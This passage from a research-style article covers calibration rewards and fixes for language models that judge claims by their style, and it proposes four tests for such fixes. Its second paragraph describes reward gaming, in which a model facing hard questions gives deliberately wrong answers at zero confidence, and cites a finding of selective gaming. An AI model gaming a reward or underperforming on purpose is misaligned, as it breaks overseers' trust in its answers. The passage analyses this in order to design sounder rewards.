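If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, which gives an expected reward of p². A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it claims certainty. Because p² rises with p, the model also does better by choosing the answer more likely to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that this method made calibration much better while maintaining accuracy, including on unfamiliar kinds of question, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration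 worse. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea to confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

The balance between the two terms affects whether the model is rewarded for trying to answer correctly. If the penalty counted double, an honest answer would earn 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is between zero and one half. On such hard questions, the model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards lead to selective gaming, with accuracy lost mainly on harder questions.

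Unlike temperature scaling, this reward favours judging claims by their content if the model can check it. Suppose a model must call each claim in the invented corpus true or false and state its confidence. Calling everything true at 60% confidence earns 0.36 per claim, going by style earns 0.50, and checking the content earns 0.90. But a model that can't check the content still earns more by learning the style. The reward stops encouraging reliance on style only if the same share of training claims is true in each style.

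### Training on false premises that look true

That suggests another remedy, which is to train on data in which well-presented premises are sometimes false. The data need both true and false premises in every format, because otherwise the model could still judge premises by their style. The experiments with invented biographies showed that changing the training mix can reverse a preference between styles without removing the reliance on style. If every cited premise in the new data were false, the model would learn to distrust citations, as some models in AuthorityBench already seemed to.

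There is little direct evidence that such training improves discernment, and one result is discouraging. Li, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 900 of their conflicts between users and databases. The model's bias fell when the wrong answer was easy to spot, such as a day of the week in place of a means of transport, but it did not fall enough when the wrong answer was plausible. The training set was small, and a small model may lack the knowledge to find subtle errors however it is trained.

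*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes a larger set of 191,817 claims, with versions that add authority, consensus, emotion or prestige. A model then checked whether each version still made the same assertion. The check passed 97.2% of the authority versions but only 80.8% of the consensus versions, perhaps because "most experts agree" easily turns a claim about the world into one about experts. The new versions were 21–41% longer on average, so a developer who trained on them would also need neutral versions padded to match, or the trained model might learn to respond to length.

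### Accepting a repair

Before starting on a repair, the developer should set aside test material and fix a pass mark. One possible mark is that acceptance of false claims falls by at least ten points, acceptance of true claims by no more than three, and d′ does not fall. The tester then runs the original and repaired models on the same claims, several times each, in four tests:

1. **Unseen formats.** A model trained on journal citations should face official letters and news reports. The 40 citation patterns that Khurana and colleagues used would allow a developer to train on 30 and test on the other ten.
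2. **Unseen subjects.** A repair trained on medicine, science and general knowledge should also work on law. Success on familiar material proves little: Jin and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on other questions raised Llama's calibration error on the exams from 0.178 to 0.251.
3. **True claims in poor dress.** The tester puts true claims into forum posts, tabloid prose and misspelt messages, along with false claims in the same styles. A model that has merely learned to prefer sober writing will reject too many of the true ones.
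4. **A realistic task.** The claim appears inside a job such as updating a protocol or estimating a figure from a workplace chat, and nobody asks for a check. Half the items contain a sound claim, so that the tester can see whether the model still uses good information.

A repair that fails the first two tests may still suit a narrow use, such as processing only hospital discharge notes, if it passes the other tests on that material. The repair should be tested again on each new model. Lai's instruction to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news corrected half of DeepSeek's false accusations, but in a small trial with GPT-5.2 it corrected 3 of 33 and turned 7 correct verdicts into new errors.
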